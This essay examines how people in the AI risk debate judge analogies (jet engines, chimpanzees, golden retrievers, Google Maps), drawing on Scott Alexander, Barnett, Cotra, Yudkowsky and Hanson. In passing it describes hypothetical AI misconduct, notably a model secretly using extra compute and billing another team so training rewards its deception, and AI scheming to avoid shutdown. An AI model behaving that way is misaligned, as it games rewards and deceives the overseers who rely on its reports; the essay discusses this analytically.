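# Double standards in judging analogies for AI risk

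## Analogies in the AI risk debate and the idea of an isolated demand for rigor

People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI often compare it to evolution, human learning, nuclear weapons, electricity or the Industrial Revolution. Matthijs Maas counted 55 analogies in a review of the literature. AI differs from each of these things in many ways, so anyone who dislikes a comparison can answer it by naming a difference. A frequent complaint is that people do this to their opponents' comparisons but never to their own.

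Two remarks by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, are typical of what provokes the complaint about double standards. TechSpot reported that in 2023 LeCun dismissed the fear that AI will take over the world as "a projection of human nature on machines". He then compared AI to the jet engine: "Turbo jets were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe." LeCun thus refuses to reason from humans to AI because machines are not human, but reasons from jet engines to AI although AI is not a jet engine either. This is not necessarily inconsistent. He may think, perhaps correctly, that the differences between humans and machines matter a lot to whether AI would seize power, and that the differences between jets and AI matter little to whether engineers can make AI safe.

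LeCun is a risk skeptic, meaning someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, or too speculative to guide policy. Risk skeptics can still expect AI to make major advances. The French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* recounts that LeCun sees no path to human-level intelligence through today's language models. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks other designs could get there within five to ten years, and that careful engineering and regulation will make them about as safe as airplanes. The investor Marc Andreessen, another skeptic, argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive. Fortune (2023) quoted his claim that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

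A risk pessimist thinks advanced AI is fairly likely to cause a catastrophe. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s. Many people are neither pessimists nor optimists. Someone might put the odds of disaster at a few percent and still want strict safeguards. Others might worry mostly about jobs or have no settled view. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, continued building AI after signing a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risk of nuclear war.

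### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with the case in question, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a schema for such arguments. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned this way about life on other planets. Earth and Mars, for example, both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon, and Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too.

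LeCun's argument has the same structure, with the jet engine as the source and advanced AI as the target. Both are complicated machines that people design and that could do great harm if built badly. Decades of engineering made jets safe, and LeCun infers that engineering will make AI safe too.

A person who argues from analogy claims only that the conclusion is plausible despite the known differences between the source and the target, which John Maynard Keynes called the "negative analogy". Every analogy involves differences, because a source and a target with every property in common would be the same thing, and there would be nothing left to infer.

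Some similarities and differences have no bearing on an analogy's conclusion, so David Hume can't have been quite right that any departure from similarity weakens the evidence in proportion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives an example of an irrelevant similarity. "Has the same color as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments: each thing stands in the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and it carries over along a chain. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do. Differences can be irrelevant too. A jet engine has turbine blades and a language model doesn't, but this has no bearing on LeCun's conclusion. It might matter a good deal, however, that a jet engine cannot form a plan to avoid being switched off, if advanced AI could.

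No one has found a rule for deciding which differences are relevant to an analogy, and according to the entry there is not even a plausible candidate. Relevance depends on the subject, and the usual rules of thumb can conflict. Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument about the planets "not unplausible" because its conclusion was so modest, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because we knew so little about what life requires. Their disagreement shows that two people can weigh the same analogy differently without either being biased, so a harsh verdict on a single analogy is poor evidence of a double standard.

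How much a difference weakens an analogy also depends on what the speaker is using the analogy for. Some analogies only illustrate an idea. Teachers use these constantly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognizes teaching as a use separate from discovery and proof. An illustration succeeds once the listener understands the idea, so nearly all differences between the things compared are harmless.

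Other analogies show that something is possible, or at least plausible enough to deserve attention. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noticed that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence on its inside, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on its inside. Since gravity weakens with the square of the distance, he suggested that electrical force might too. This gave physicists a reason to investigate the idea, and asking what probability Priestley had established for it would miss the point.

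An analogy must meet the highest standard when it is used to show that something is probable. The speaker wants the listener to consider the conclusion more likely because the two cases are alike, so any difference that bears on the outcome must be counted against it.

The jet engine can serve as an illustration, as proof that something is possible, or as a forecast. In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun describes a foolish plan to build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand passengers without testing it. The example is hard to fault as an illustration of how engineers work. Jets also show that a dangerous machine can become safe, but it is less clear that they show AI *probably* will. Time's editors added a note about the trial and error behind aviation's safety record, and a pessimist would say that if a powerful enough AI fails once, there may be no one able to learn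 from the failure. If that is correct, it seriously weakens the forecast but doesn't affect the illustration. Critics misjudge an illustration when they attack it as a forecast, and speakers also misjudge the analogy when they offer it as a forecast and then, under pressure, call it an illustration.

### Isolated demands for rigor

The usual name for the complaint comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, August 14, 2014), which is not about AI. Alexander starts from a joke by the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, the ancient Greek who held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Suppose Heraclitus buys an ox, and a neighbor claims an equal right to it because the animal has changed and so is no longer the one he bought. Perry guesses that Heraclitus would quickly come up with a weaker notion of identity that was good enough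 for oxen.

Alexander then imagines Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, he explains that identity does not exist and therefore nobody owns any cows. But when he deposits the proceeds at the bank, he expects the banker to recognize him next week. Alexander says Heraclitus could respectably live by his theory and give up property altogether, or treat it as a deep truth with little bearing on daily life. The problem arises "if he only applies his new theory when he wants other people's cows". An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that someone applies to an opponent's argument but not to their own arguments of the same kind.

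Strictness itself is not a fault, as Alexander shows with an imagined Science Czar who reviews research on the minimum wage. Economists bring him a study that finds a benefit, with a p-value below 0.05 (a common threshold for statistical significance). The Czar wants 0.01. When they come back with 0.01, he objects that the study is only correlational. When they run a randomized trial across entire countries, he worries that other teams may have left contrary results unpublished. Each objection is sound, and Alexander sides with the Czar up to this point. Then somebody finds a statistically insignificant trend against the minimum wage in six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the question settled. His earlier objections are still sound, but we now know that he does not believe in them.

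A critic who is equally strict about everything is therefore not making an isolated demand for rigor. Alexander says he does not object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is that demanding about everything. Likewise, someone who thinks no analogy can tell us anything about AI, and who never relies on one, may be mistaken but is not applying a double standard.

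An argument can still be wrong when its critic applies a double standard. *Divergence causes isolated demands for rigor*, a later post on the same theme, discusses the Bates method, a set of eye exercises meant to improve sight. Critics warn that its followers may drive without their glasses or neglect ordinary eye care. People who wear glasses can forget them too, so the post's author dismisses these objections as isolated demands. The method still fails, because there is no good evidence that exercises change how the eye bends light. The author worries that the weak objections make readers distrust the good one. A critic with one strong objection to an AI analogy runs the same risk by adding others that would rule out every analogy.

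Alexander's phrase has since spread to many other debates, including the one about AI, and Matthew Barnett discussed the problem in a 2024 post on AI risk analogies. A more neutral term is asymmetric scrutiny, which means examining one analogy more strictly than another, for good reasons or bad. A double standard is asymmetric scrutiny without a good reason. Heraclitus's only reason is that he wants the cows, but real critics sometimes have a good one.

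A double standard is also easy to confuse with choosing only convenient analogies. A skeptic who always brings up jet engines and never asbestos gives a lopsided picture, as does a pessimist who does the reverse. Yet either of them might judge both comparisons fairly if asked. Their fault is leaving out the analogies that don't suit them. A double standard shows only when the same person rejects one analogy for a defect and accepts another with the same defect.

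The other is special pleading, which means accepting a general rule and then exempting one's own case without a good reason. "You can't predict AI from past technologies, but the history of electricity shows that we'll adapt" is special pleading because the speaker states a rule and then breaks it. Someone can apply a double standard without stating a rule, as most people who apply one probably do.

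### Reference class tennis

When two people each choose convenient analogies, their debate becomes a game. A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes are used to estimate the odds in a new case. Psychologists have found that this method works very well for some things. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they had usually finished in the past. They would have made better predictions by relying on their own record and ignoring their plans. Forecasters call reasoning from past cases the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the current case the inside view.

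The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky were already disagreeing about which past cases resemble the arrival of advanced AI on a futurist mailing list in October 2005. Yudkowsky thought that no past situation was similar enough. Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that you could always count how many earlier predictions of supposedly unprecedented events came true. A further reply in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* objected that if the right reference class is not obvious, you cannot make one up and call the result an outside view.

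The phrase "reference class tennis" seems to have appeared four years later. On November 25, 2009, taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, recommended judging unconventional claims by the track record of similar ones (*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, 2009). Yudkowsky commented that a remarkable number of disputes end in "a game of reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its preferred set of similar cases. Another commenter asked whether a bear is dangerous, since it is a large predator but also a land mammal, and most land mammals are harmless.

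Yudkowsky explained the idea at more length a few months later, in Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where three classes compete to predict what self-improving AI will do:

| Who serves it | Reference class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which (taw alleged) came true | Nothing much happens |
| Hanson | Past jumps in growth: animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up, doubling every week or two |
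| Yudkowsky, hypothetically | The origin of life; the start of human design | One AI improves itself very fast |

Yudkowsky points out that whichever of these happens, people will be able to say afterward that it was similar to the matching class and dissimilar to the others, so the classes don't help predict the outcome. Student essays are different because each new essay is like another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many, whereas farming and the origin of life did not come from the same barrel. Yudkowsky would rather look at causes and settle for weak, vague predictions.

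Both sides can keep proposing their own reference classes without applying a double standard. A double standard arises when one side rejects the other's class for a difference from AI that its own class shares. Yudkowsky's reference class is a poor example, since he offers it only as what he would say if he were to argue this way, and then declines to. Hanson comes closer to making an accusation. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson warns readers to expect excuses for why the next great transition is an exception to the historical pattern, much as people once said that the old rules did not apply to the dotcom economy. He is charging people with special pleading before they have made their case. The warning can be fair, but it can also make every honest difference sound like an excuse, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about it.

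Hanson thought the complaint unfair. He replied that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never proposed to end the discussion with one projection. He objected mainly to Yudkowsky's causal reasoning, which rests on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and he wanted to see how other people had fared when they relied on them. The earlier thread had reached a similar standoff, in which taw insisted that even a fairly bad reference class beats the best inside view anyone can realistically expect. There, Hanson suggested collecting old controversies, recording which style of argument each side had used, and checking who turned out to be right. He said he was skeptical of Yudkowsky's method but would defer to the data.

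## How to show that a critic is applying a double standard

An accuser has to show that the critic judged two analogies differently and had no good reason to. People often skip this work, because a harsh verdict placed next to a kind one already looks damning. The charge is sound if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The same person, or a single text, judges both analogies. If one pessimist rejects an analogy and another pessimist accepts a similar one, there may be two people with one standard each.
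2. Both analogies have the same role. One good case can show that something is possible, but a forecast needs a case that is typical in the right ways, so it is fair to ask more of the forecast.
3. The difference that the critic cites against the rejected analogy also holds for the accepted one, or the accepted one has some other difference that is at least as serious. Otherwise the critic may simply have found a defect in one analogy that the other lacks.
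4. The critic does not address that difference. Someone who admits the flaw in a favored analogy, and then explains why it does little harm or trusts the analogy less because of it, has applied the standard to both.
5. No good reason for a stricter test is available. Critics often leave their reasons unsaid, especially in conversation, so the accuser should look for one (much better evidence about one of the sources, for example) before deciding that there isn't any.

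Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether one difference is "at least as serious" as another. The philosopher Mary Hesse's theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers some help. Hesse separates the likeness between source and target from the causal connections inside the source, and considers an analogy unacceptable if we already know that the target lacks the properties and causes that were essential in the source. So it helps to ask why the source turned out as it did and whether the same cause would operate in AI. For the jet engine the cause was trial and error, so it would be a serious difference if nobody could learn from an AI's failures.

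The method is limited because people can draw analogies without knowing how the source works. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, without knowing of any cause that connected the twelve properties to this one. A difference can still matter in such cases, but it is much harder to prove that it matters as much as some other difference.

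LeCun, for example, objects to projecting human nature onto machines. That objection doesn't apply to his comparison of AI to jet engines, so anyone accusing him of a double standard has to find another flaw in the comparison. The obvious one is that a jet engine can't scheme against its mechanics, as advanced AI perhaps could. But in his remark about projection, LeCun in effect denies that machines would have a motive to scheme. He may be wrong, in which case the jet engine is a bad guide to AI. The charge of a double standard still fails, because he has addressed the difference.

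If all five conditions hold, the critic has to change at least one of the two judgments, but the accuser has not shown whether the rejected analogy deserves more credit or the accepted one deserves less. Logicians call this kind of reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments* (Lumer, 2011) describes the traditional view that it is a legitimate request for consistency but not a good argument. *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives it more weight, arguing that hypocrisy often bears on an issue indirectly, for instance by casting doubt on a speaker's sincerity or competence. Showing that a pessimist about AI judges analogies by their conclusions gives readers a reason to rely less on that pessimist's judgment of analogies, but it tells them nothing new about AI.

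### Barnett's charge against Ajeya Cotra

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) makes the best-known accusation of this kind against people who worry about AI risk. The post opens with ten comparisons Barnett had come across, including Stuart Russell's to superior aliens who come to be our slaves, Geoffrey Hinton's to nuclear weapons and Joe Carlsmith's to an engineered virus. Barnett thinks people mostly choose such analogies for the image they evoke, and that audiences come away with a detailed but false picture of how AI will behave.

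His main example is an interview with Ajeya Cotra on the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in late March 2023. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy and worked on the danger that powerful AI systems might pursue goals that people don't share. The host, Rob Wiblin, went through several analogies for AI, including octopuses and aliens, and asked whether any others were worth highlighting. Cotra repeated one from an art podcast, that building AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be cute and charming but "could just tear off your face when it's an adult". She recalled stories of primatologists who took baby chimps into their homes. In one, a chimp went for walks in the neighborhood and visited grocery stores, and the community loved it, until one day something frightened it and it killed the person who had been like its parent.

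Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever "would have been equally valid". He admits that the reason is hard to know, but suspects that a retriever would have undermined her thesis.

Barnett then turns to an analogy that Cotra rejects. Wiblin had suggested that people who aren't troubled by AI perhaps think of it as a tool that people designed, and Cotra gave Google Maps as an example. She thought the analogy failed because programmers planned Google Maps and wrote code to match the plan, whereas developers don't produce modern AI that way. Barnett agrees that Google Maps is a bad analogy. But he doubts that the chimp analogy is much better, and asks whether people on Cotra's side shouldn't apply "the same degree of rigor" to their own analogies.

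There are two complaints here, and only the one about Google Maps alleges a double standard. Cotra turned down Google Maps and embraced the chimpanzee, so there are two judgments by one person to compare. She never turned down the golden retriever, because nobody in the conversation mentioned dogs. Leaving it out was at most a case of choosing convenient analogies. (Barnett makes a similar complaint about pessimists who compare AI training to evolution when they could have compared it to the learning a person does in one lifetime.)

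### Google Maps, the chimpanzee and the golden retriever

The retriever is still useful for working out which differences matter. This table shows some ways the three sources differ from AI, or from the advanced AI that people worry about.

| Possible difference from AI | Google Maps | Chimpanzee raised by people | Golden retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers wrote its behavior by hand, whereas AI acquires its behavior in training | Yes | No | No |
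| It has no goals of its own, whereas advanced AI may have some | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody selected its character to suit people, whereas developers try to do this with AI | No | Yes | No |
| It is an animal with a body and a long evolutionary past | No | Yes | Yes |
| It did not learn from human writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It cannot outthink people in general, whereas advanced AI might | Yes | Yes | Yes |

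Cotra's stated objection to Google Maps, in the top row, does not apply to the chimpanzee. No one programmed the chimpanzee's behavior, which comes from its genes and upbringing. The people who raise it can influence how it behaves, but they can't see or specify what goes on in its head. In this respect, a trained neural network is more like a chimpanzee than like Google Maps. So the charge of a double standard fails the third condition on the difference Cotra cited.

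Barnett asks whether the chimp analogy is "really so much better", which suggests that both analogies are badly flawed. They may well be, but that isn't enough to show a double standard. Any two analogies for AI will both have flaws, so by that test, preferring any analogy to another would be a double standard.

Cotra also gave a positive reason for her preference. She told Wiblin that developers produce AI systems through a "black box search procedure" that deliberately rewards the systems for being creative, acting as agents and understanding their situation. To her this "feels much more like breeding or raising" an animal than like writing software. The quotation in Barnett's post ends just before this passage, and so does the longer extract he later posted in the comments. Cotra compared the two analogies on the point she thought mattered most, whether people understand what they are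 making, but a reader who has seen only the extract could easily think that she rejected Google Maps for one flaw without holding the chimpanzee to the same standard.

### Whether the breeding of dogs restores the charge

Rows further down the table strengthen Barnett's case. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans, but nobody has done this with chimpanzees, so a chimp that grows up in a house is still a wild animal. AI is closer to the dog in this respect, since developers decide what it learns from and which behavior to reward. Barnett expects future AIs to be "deliberately shaped by us" and selected for their usefulness.

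This difference looks serious in light of Hesse's question about causes. Pet chimpanzees sometimes attack their owners, surely in part because no one ever bred the aggression out of them. If so, the chimpanzee analogy depends on a cause that may be weaker or absent in AI, and someone who offers it as a forecast should say so. One could even argue that both analogies misstate how much control people have over an AI's character, since the Google Maps analogy exaggerates it and the chimpanzee analogy understates it. Cotra objected to the exaggeration but didn't mention the understatement when she brought up the chimpanzee.

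Some people worried about AI risk, and not only skeptics, take the comparison with breeding seriously. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately disempower humanity. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) calls animal breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because people can deliberately shape the training. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction, and thinks they would quite likely do both across the present range of human behavior. If the friendliest and smartest of them kept running the program carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. Christiano draws a "much more tentative conclusion" from this than Yudkowsky draws from natural selection.

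*Selective Breeding as a Better Analogy for Gradient Descent*, a reply to a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the idea to dogs. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little to improve its performance. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and those that do are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. The post's author finds this "somewhat reassuring" and thinks training may work even better than breeding, since a breeder has to wait for lucky mutations while gradient descent can correct each unwanted behavior directly. But the author doesn't think dogs settle the matter, because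 a superintelligent dog might love humans and still prefer to replace them with better owners.

So the retriever deserves a place in the discussion. It is less clear that it can convict Cotra, for two reasons.

Earlier in the interview, Cotra had discussed whether shaping an AI's behavior gives it a good character. In her example, developers ask a model to write some code, give it a limited budget of computing power for experiments, and reward it for writing good code and using little of the budget. If the model secretly uses extra computing power and charges it to another team, its code gets better, and developers who don't notice will reward the cheating. On this view, people could spend years selecting for honesty and end up with an AI that is good at deceiving them. If Cotra is right, the retriever analogy is misleading in a way that the chimpanzee analogy is not, because a breeder can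 usually tell when a dog has bitten someone, while developers may not notice that an AI has cheated. She didn't present this as a defense of the chimpanzee analogy, and a skeptic may think that developers will catch most of the cheating. But it is hard to accuse her of ignoring the difference, since her example addresses it.

The two analogies also seem to have different roles. Cotra's chimpanzee, which "could" tear off your face, shows that years of good behavior don't guarantee more of it. One fatal attack is enough to show this, and no number of gentle retrievers would refute it. The Google Maps analogy needs more support. As Wiblin described it, the analogy explains why some people see no reason to expect AI to get out of control, and that reasoning depends heavily on whether AI resembles the tools that have stayed under control.

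Barnett anticipates part of this. He agrees that the chimpanzee analogy works well if Cotra only wanted to show that AI could logically end up with the wrong goals. He objects to using it to show that this is plausible, or as a general "mental model" of AI. He has a point, since Wiblin had asked for mental models, and Cotra's remark that AI feels more like breeding or raising goes beyond logical possibility. Someone who hears the interview may well remember AI as a kind of chimpanzee. If Cotra intended this, the two roles are close enough to compare, and she should have explained why AI would be more like a wild animal than a tame one.

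The evidence still doesn't show a double standard, because Cotra also criticized the analogies that suit her side. She told Wiblin that "no analogy is perfect" and that there is no substitute for careful experiments. She pointed out that AI systems learn from human words, and so should share our picture of the world more than aliens would. She also named an important difference between AI training and evolution. General disclaimers like "no analogy is perfect" are easy to make, and they wouldn't excuse her if she had then used the chimpanzee analogy as proof. Her specific objections to analogies that favor her own view are much better evidence that she examines the analogies on both sides.

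What survives of Barnett's charge is the milder complaint that the interview included dangerous animals and no tame ones.

### Replies to Barnett's post

Most of the people who objected to the post thought that Barnett had mistaken ordinary disagreement for bias. Chris Leong, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that people naturally criticize analogies they find unhelpful, since no one has ever embraced every analogy. Leong agreed that it would be bad to reject analogies in general when they support the other side but accept them when they support one's own. But he doubted that this was happening. Perhaps someone had told Barnett that analogies are often misleading, and Barnett had taken this reminder to check analogies as a rejection of all of them.

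Leong is right that preferring some analogies to others is harmless in itself. But everyone thinks their own favorites are apt, including people who apply a double standard, so calling an analogy apt doesn't rule one out unless the critic explains what makes it apt. Barnett replied by asking Leong to address his examples. He saw little reason to think that chimpanzees are a more natural comparison than golden retrievers.

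Leong agreed that a retriever or a child would have been a nice addition, but he thought the interview had handled the chimpanzee example pretty well because Wiblin had immediately brought up the opposing picture of AI as a tool. He also defended the choice of a chimpanzee. Many people, he said, compare AI to a child and assume that it will become good if we treat it well, and the chimpanzee comparison could be used to warn them that appearances can deceive. This kind of explanation can justify choosing one animal over another. Barnett accepted that appearances can deceive but saw no strong reason to think that they are doing so with AI. By then the two were mostly arguing about AI itself, and it is hard to see any double standard in their remaining disagreement.

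Another commenter objected that critics, including Barnett, attack the thing AI is compared to when they should consider the point of the comparison. Future AI will resemble aliens, domesticated animals and today's language models in some ways and differ greatly from them in others. The commenter refused to say whether AI is more like an alien or a dog *overall*. He gave the example of someone who had compared language models to mattresses. Replying that you can sleep on a mattress but not on a language model would be annoying and unhelpful.

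This is a strong objection to anyone who judges the chimpanzee analogy without asking what Cotra meant to show with it. Barnett agreed that an analogy can help or mislead depending on the argument, but said his complaint was about selective pushback. From what he admitted was unreliable memory, people on forums like LessWrong objected far more when he compared AI to domesticated animals than he would expect if he compared it to aliens. The commenter suggested that they might simply have disagreed with the point he was making. Even if Barnett remembers correctly, the people who objected to the domesticated animal analogy may not be the same people who would accept the alien one. Unless some of them are, he hasn't shown that anyone judges the two analogies by different standards.

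Several readers made the same accusation against Barnett. His post describes a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and provide friendship to hundreds of millions of people. One reader complained that this makes AIs sound like children, a reassuring analogy that Barnett doesn't admit to using. Another reader, David Manheim, objected to Barnett's claim that his picture was a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. To Manheim, this looked like "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" and was less open than an explicit analogy.

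As with Cotra, there is some unevenness in how Barnett treats analogies, but not enough to establish a double standard. He judges both his own pictures and other people's, and he defends the difference in treatment by saying they have different roles. He calls this passage "a deliberately evocative picture" and not an argument, and in a footnote he allows anyone to use an analogy to convey how they personally see things. This is a good defense, but only a partial one. Barnett also complains that other people's analogies give audiences a false picture whatever the speaker intends, and labeling his own picture as evocative does not stop it from doing the same. However, he is open about having used analogies "a number of times" himself, and his main recommendation is to rely on them less.

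### Common errors in making the charge

The easiest mistake is to blame one person for what an ally said. Barnett writes that "many proponents of AI risk" readily criticize the comparison to a toaster, and then asks about the comparison to a chimpanzee, but Cotra is the only person he quotes on both. The others may never have mentioned a chimpanzee. It would be just as unfair to accuse "the skeptics" of inconsistency by combining Andreessen's comparison to a toaster with LeCun's comparison to a jet engine.

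Barnett has a related complaint about Cotra and Wiblin. He calls the Google Maps comparison a "weakman", a weak argument that some opponents really make and that a critic treats as typical of them all. Holden Karnofsky did use the comparison in 2012, but according to Barnett, thoughtful optimists such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson did not see AI that way by 2024. Leong replied that lots of people do think of AI as a tool. Barnett and Leong can both be right, because Wiblin was guessing at the views of people who are "not troubled by any of this at all", and a good answer to them doesn't address Hanson's views.

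People also go wrong by treating an illustration as an argument. Barnett's list of ten analogies includes the writer skluug's line that AI risk is like *Terminator*. skluug commented that this was not really an analogy like the others, because the film is literally about an AI that goes rogue. skluug's point was that people will notice the resemblance anyway, so it makes no sense to contradict them. Anyone who paired that line with a rejected forecast would be comparing statements made for different purposes.

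A simple check is to ask what conclusion the speaker draws. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* separates comparisons that merely put two things in the same category from arguments that draw an unintuitive conclusion from the comparison. "AI might do more harm than good, like cigarettes" only groups the two together. If the speaker adds that AI should therefore face government regulation, as cigarettes do, this becomes an argument, and it is fair to ask whether the differences between AI and cigarettes undermine it. If the speaker leaves the conclusion unstated, as often happens, the accuser should at least say which conclusion they have assumed.

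The third mistake is to count differences without weighing them. The totals depend on how one divides up the rows. In the table above, Google Maps and the chimpanzee each differ from AI in four ways and the golden retriever in three. If we replace "an animal with a body" with separate rows for fur, lungs and an appetite, the retriever has more differences than Google Maps, although nothing about dogs or AI has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes "the more differences, the weaker the analogy" among the usual textbook guidelines, and then raises the problem of how to count them.

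None of the three sources can outthink people in general. If advanced AI can, that difference may matter more to its safety than anything else in the table. But all three sources share this flaw, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another as a forecast. A skeptic who rejects the chimpanzee on this ground has to be just as doubtful about the retriever, and a pessimist who uses it against Google Maps has to explain why it doesn't also count against the chimpanzee.

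## When stricter scrutiny of one analogy is justified

Four considerations might justify examining one analogy more strictly than another. The argument may depend more on one analogy. AI may share the cause of the outcome in one source case but not in the other. One analogy may support a decision that is more burdensome or harder to reverse. And one may conflict with something the critic already has good reason to believe.

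Being stricter about an analogy can mean spending longer looking for flaws in it, trusting its conclusion less, or wanting more certainty before acting on it. A reason for one of these may not be a reason for the others. For example, high stakes are a reason to check an analogy carefully, but they don't make it less accurate.

### When one analogy carries more of the argument

Some arguments depend on their analogy much more than others, and removing the analogy shows how much. Without the chimpanzee analogy, Ajeya Cotra still has her example of an AI that earns rewards by cheating where developers don't look. Someone whose only reason to expect trouble from AI is that pet chimpanzees have attacked their owners would have no argument left. The same analogy therefore needs much stricter scrutiny in that person's argument than in Cotra's.

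This reason is sound, but it only justifies extra effort. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that how long to spend on an argument is a practical question, which can depend on whether you have a flight to catch, while how confident you should be depends on your evidence. A busy critic can reasonably examine only the analogy that an argument depends on, but has then learned nothing about the others. A pessimist who spends a month on the jet engine analogy and an afternoon on the evolution analogy will probably know of more flaws in the jet engine analogy.

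People can also easily misjudge how much an argument depends on an analogy. They tend to think an opponent's whole view depends on a comparison, but see their own comparisons as mere illustrations. A critic who relies on this reason should therefore remove their own analogies too and see what is left. In the remarks by Yann LeCun quoted earlier, his denial that machines would want power doesn't depend on the jet engine analogy, but his confidence that engineers will make AI reliable loses most of its support without it.

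### When AI shares the cause

This is the best of the four reasons for stricter scrutiny, because it concerns how closely the two things being compared resemble each other. A critic who doubts the jet engine analogy because people may be unable to learn from an AI's failures can defend that objection without mentioning which side of the debate it helps.

Critics go wrong when they look for causes on one side only. Kelly imagines two neighboring states, one of which has the death penalty and a lower murder rate. Someone who already believes that executions deter murder will assume the death penalty explains the difference and look no further. Someone who doubts that they do will search for another explanation and is more likely to find one. Kelly thinks the doubter is then right to treat the figures as weaker support, because how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which rival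 explanations you know about. He gives the historical example of the argument that God must have designed living things because they suit their surroundings so well. Darwin weakened that argument merely by supplying a second explanation, even for people who saw no reason to prefer his.

Suppose a skeptic says pet chimpanzees attack because nobody bred the aggression out of them, but takes it for granted that jets became safe because engineers are careful. The first explanation may well be correct. But an equally determined search would find other explanations for the safety of jets, such as regulators' power to ground unsafe aircraft and investigators' ability to study the wreckage after a crash. Some of these causes might carry over to AI better than others. The skeptic's distrust of the chimpanzee analogy is justified only if the jet analogy would still look better after equal scrutiny.

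Sometimes the causal difference used to reject an analogy is itself in dispute. A skeptic may reject every comparison between AI and a dangerous animal on the grounds that AI has no drives of its own, and a pessimist may reject every comparison with a tool on the grounds that advanced AI will have goals. Either difference would matter if it were real, but each side needs evidence for its claim that doesn't assume a view of how dangerous AI is.

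### When one analogy supports a costlier decision

People often ask more of an analogy when a mistake would be expensive. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives a formula from decision theory for how sure someone should be before accepting a claim:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A false alarm here means adopting a drastic policy against a danger that doesn't exist, and a miss means ignoring a real one. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and a good analogy persuades both to raise it to 20%. One thinks a miss would be six times as bad as a false alarm, so this person supports the policy only if the chance is above 1/7, or about 14%. The other thinks a miss would be only twice as bad, so this person's threshold is 1/3. The first person now supports the policy and the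 second still opposes it, although they agree about the analogy.

The second person can reasonably say "that isn't enough to convince me," but it would be a mistake to add that the analogy is weak. According to MacCoun, if a mistake in one direction would do more harm than a mistake in the other, that can justify an unequal standard for a yes-or-no verdict, but not a different judgment of how strong the same evidence is. In practice, people very easily go from applying a stricter standard to judging the evidence weaker.

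Both sides of the AI debate appeal to the stakes to demand more of the other side's analogies. Pessimists point out that extinction is permanent. They conclude that even a rather weak analogy is reason enough for caution, and that a reassuring one should have to meet a very high standard. Skeptics can reply that a worldwide halt might give governments dangerous powers of surveillance and would delay new medicines, and that people who die waiting for a cure can't be brought back either. They can therefore argue that alarming analogies should meet the high standard. Much of the quarrel over the burden of proof is about whether to treat AI as safe until it is shown to be dangerous or the reverse, and neither starting point follows from the evidence about AI.

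An argument for stricter scrutiny is much more useful when it names a policy. A rule that companies must report accidents does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so it needs little support, far less than a thirty-year ban on training large models. The same analogy could justify the reporting rule and fall far short of justifying the ban. A pessimist who says only that the stakes are enormous, or a skeptic who says only that regulation is harmful, hasn't yet given a reason to be stricter with any particular analogy.

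Both sides also have to count unlikely disasters in the same way. Anyone who counts a small chance of extinction also has to count a small chance that the measures against it lead to permanent tyranny. A pessimist who treats extinction as infinitely bad has a threshold of zero, so every alarming analogy about AI passes, but so does any analogy suggesting that halting AI development would leave humanity to die of something AI could have prevented.

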